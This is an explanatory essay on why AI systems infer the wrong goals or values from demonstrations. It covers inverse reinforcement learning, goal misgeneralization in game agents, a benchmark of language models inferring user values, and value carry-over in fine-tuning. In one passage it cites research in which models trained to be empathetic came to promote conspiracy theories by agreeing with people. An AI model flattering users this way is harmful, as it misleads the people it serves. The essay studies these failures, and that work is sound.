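Both rewards fit every demonstration, and a thousand more demonstrations of the same two scenes would not show which one is right. An arm that had learned the spill reward would rush past the hand if the cup were empty, so a single demonstration with an empty cup near a hand would rule out one reward. An arm that copies movements without inferring a reward has the same problem, because its network can associate slowing down with either the hand or the liquid.

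Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a given behaviour. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, a policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a) · (I − γP_π)⁻¹ · R ≥ 0.

P_π contains the probabilities of moving between situations under the observed policy, and P_a contains the same probabilities when the agent takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The last two factors together give the long-run reward from each situation, so the inequality means that switching to another action would never improve the result. A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies it, since every behaviour is then equally good. If a reward satisfies the inequality, so does any positive multiple of it.

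Confusing hands with spills is harmful, unlike a change of scale. Amin and Singh show that an observer can remove the harmful kind of ambiguity by watching the agent in well-chosen environments. In their example, an agent always walks to square x, and the observer can't tell whether it also likes square y on the way. The observer can find out by moving the walls so that the agent has to choose between x and y. In their simulations, where the best square was worth 10 points, even their best estimate after watching a single maze was wrong by more than 5 points on at least one square.

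*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an observer doesn't need to find the true reward if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome in the intended application. This is why an arm with the wrong reward can pass the conflict test at the familiar counter and still fail in a new kitchen.

### Preferences and mistakes look alike

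Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts in its own best interest, but people make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a person as a reward combined with a *planner*, which includes all the person's biases and turns the reward into actions, which are all the observer sees.

Consider three explanations of why someone slows the arm near a hand:

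- They want to protect the hand and choose sensible actions.
- They want to hit the hand and always choose the worst action for that purpose.
- They have no preference at all and simply move this way.

All three predict the same movements in every possible environment, so choosing better scenes cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

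Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't identify the right one here. The malicious explanation is the sensible one with two signs reversed, so the computer programs that describe them are about the same length. The explanation without preferences is shorter still, because it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. A believable explanation must also specify the person's biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this detail makes it longer than the explanation without preferences.

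An operator may move slowly because the controls are awkward, and a robot arm could mistake this for caution. To tell the difference, the arm needs assumptions about how people make mistakes. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree on when someone has acted against their own interests. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several methods that estimated a reward more accurately by modelling people's errors. However, those methods assumed that people's behaviour stays the same over time, which wouldn't hold for an operator still getting used to the controls.

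What people say about their aims is also evidence. Trusting it requires an assumption too, since people can be wrong about themselves, but hearing someone say "mind her hand" would immediately rule out the spill reward. This may be part of why training on reasons helped Claude more than training on good behaviour alone.

### Wrong goals without any pretraining

Game-playing agents can learn the wrong goal without a human teacher or earlier training. The CoinRun agents dodged obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin. They were trained from scratch and rewarded only for getting the coin, so they had no earlier goal that could have overridden it. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* and expect it when a substitute goal is correlated with the real one during training and is either easier to learn or gives more frequent feedback.

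In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening a chest. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents usually gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the spare keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward.

In a third game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Both choices fit the training equally well, so whether this counts as an error depends on what the designers intended. It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will pick. Brown and Young trained agents on similar mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour (*Understanding Goal Generalisation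 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

More varied training usually helps, but how much variety is needed depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a CoinRun level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere. In a maze where agents had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues needed to vary the cheese's position over a much larger area before the agents stopped relying on its usual corner.

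### Guessing what a user cares about

Language models face the same ambiguity when they infer a person's preferences from past choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* tests whether they attribute those choices to a "deep" value or a superficial feature. In one case, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI tools for reviewing contracts. The preferred tool always avoids harming people and adapts to its users, while the rejected one always corrects its past errors and works in a fixed way. The deep values are avoiding harm and correcting errors, and the superficial feature is whether the tool is adaptive or fixed.

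After 5, 20 or 40 such examples, the researchers swap the features. The model must predict whether the user would choose a fixed tool that avoids harm or an adaptive one that corrects errors. The *deep value generalization rate* is the share of predictions that follow the value.

Across nine models, the rate was 30%, and every model scored below the 50% that random guessing would give. Size didn't help. The smaller model did better in three of five pairs from the same family, and the average difference within a pair was 7 percentage points. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than current ones.

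The number of examples made almost no difference, as one would expect from the cups and hands. The 30% therefore measures a tendency the models already had, and the researchers suggest treating their results as a test of biases learned from earlier data. Telling the models to generalise from the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%. Asking them to reason first lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features.

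A low rate isn't necessarily a mistake, because the user might really care about adaptive tools. To check that people could recognise the values, the researchers told participants which value a user preferred, and participants predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. But this was easier than inferring the value from examples, so we still don't know how people would score on the benchmark. The models also only read the examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning on them might have a different effect.

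### What else changes when a model learns one value

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to teach them one value at a time. They used 66 values from Claude's constitution and four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families. For each of 49 values, they trained one copy of each model with DPO on 4,000 comparisons in which the preferred reply clearly expressed the value better. They trained other copies with SFT on generated examples. They tested every copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions.

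To measure how training on one value affected another, they compared how often the model's actions supported the second value before and after:

carry-over = (after − before) / (1 − before) if support rose, or (after − before) / before if it fell.

For example, suppose a model supports privacy 60% of the time. If training on honesty raises this to 70%, the carry-over is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If training instead lowers it to 45%, the carry-over is −0.15/0.6, or −0.25.

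Training consistently strengthened the value it targeted. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Predictions based on the model's internal activity were the most accurate. One method compares this activity for replies that support a value and replies that oppose it, which gives a direction inside the network for each value. The closer two values' directions are, the more training on one should strengthen the other. The best methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45, where the highest possible was about 0.89.

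A developer therefore can't tell from the names of two values whether teaching one will also teach the other. The behaviour that the model associates with each value matters more. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. This may be because the models had learned to agree with people, which often accompanies empathy but isn't the same thing.

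The models also followed the target value in new scenarios, so the results don't prove that models learn only the outward signs of a value. Most of the variation in carry-over also remains unexplained. Because two values competed in each scenario, a negative score may partly reflect a change in priorities rather than a weaker commitment.

The researchers trained a Qwen model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into its conversations a reply that violated those values. Models were more likely to return to their values if the six had similar directions inside the network, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no significant effect.

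### Early learning can make observation more useful

When human examples fit several explanations, what a system already knows can help it find the right one. A robot arm that has never learned what a hand is can't learn from a few demonstrations to protect hands. So people may be able to teach a system a value only because of its early training.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a related idea with skills in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while doing household tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned a robot model, π0.5, on equal parts of this video and robot data from the most similar task. Each task had only three to five hours of human video, which showed something missing from the robot data, such as an unfamiliar home or a new rule.

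Adding the human video raised the robot's success rate at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. Its score for clearing unfamiliar objects from a table rose less, from 53 to 63. In another task, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human video showed sorting by colour. Without the video, the robot placed eggs at random and its sorting accuracy was 57%. Adding the video raised this to 78%.

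The gains from human video grew with the diversity of pretraining. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on different fractions of the company's combinations of scenes and tasks. Human video didn't help models pretrained on none or a quarter of the combinations, but it helped considerably with three-quarters or all of them, and adding data from other kinds of robot helped further. On the egg task, more diverse pretraining did little for a robot trained without the human video but greatly improved one trained with it.

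To see why, the researchers compared the model's internal representations of human and robot data. Without robot pretraining, the representations formed two separate groups, which overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse. The model may have learned to treat a person's hand and a robot's gripper as doing the same thing. The amount of pretraining data probably grew along with its diversity, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

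This is good evidence that a stronger first stage can help a robot learn from people, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity about values. The sorting rule was visible in the video. If the people had been sorting eggs by freshness, and all the brown eggs happened to be fresher, the same video would have fitted both rules. More diverse pretraining might help the robot see the eggs better without helping it learn which property mattered.

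Early learning can also favour the wrong explanation, as it may have done in *Deep Value Benchmark*. Sometimes early training determines which motive a model learns, as the midtraining documents did for Baines and colleagues' crew models. It can then look as if early training overrode what people taught, even if the later examples never favoured either motive.

### Telling an overridden value from one never learned

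Suppose the arm slows down for bare hands but moves quickly past a hand in an oven glove. It may have learned to protect people, but its old habit of moving fast overrode that value in the new situation. It may have learned only to slow down for bare skin. Or the old habit may have kept it from learning the broader value.

Brown and Young found evidence that early goals can block later ones in this way. They trained maze agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them on a second object. When they tested each agent's preferences on 276 pairs of objects, those from the first stage often persisted. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, agents also valued the second goal's new shape much less than when the goals had nothing in common. Looking for red things already worked, so training taught them less about the shape.

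To distinguish these explanations, engineers could again use a second arm with equal skills but no habit of speed. They would first check that both arms can detect a gloved hand, then give both the same demonstrations.

| Arm with the speed habit | Arm without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rushes past the glove | Rushes past the glove | The demonstrations didn't teach the broader value |
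| Rushes past the glove | Slows down | The speed habit overrode the value or prevented the arm from learning it |
| Slows down | Rushes past the glove | Early training helped the arm learn the broader value |
| Slows down | Slows down | The demonstrations were enough for both arms |

If only the arm with the speed habit rushes, the engineers still need to find out whether it ever learned the value. They could test it throughout the demonstration stage to see whether it slowed down for gloves at first and later stopped doing so. They could also try to bring the behaviour back without teaching it again.

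*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why failing a test doesn't prove a model has lost a behaviour. The researchers taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. Apart from the labels, the questions were identical. After RL on the A questions alone, accuracy on them rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the same questions when they were labelled A, but RL had made it respond as Alice almost every time. While teaching the model the two characters, the researchers had checked each one's behaviour by writing the opening words of the reply themselves. If starting a reply as Bob still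 produced correct answers to B questions after RL, then RL would have suppressed Bob's behaviour rather than erased it.

A few new demonstrations could also help identify the cause. The engineers could show both arms how to pass an oven glove slowly, then test them with mittens and long sleeves. If both arms slow down, the original demonstrations were probably too narrow. If only the arm without the speed habit slows down, the old habit is probably still preventing the other arm from doing so.
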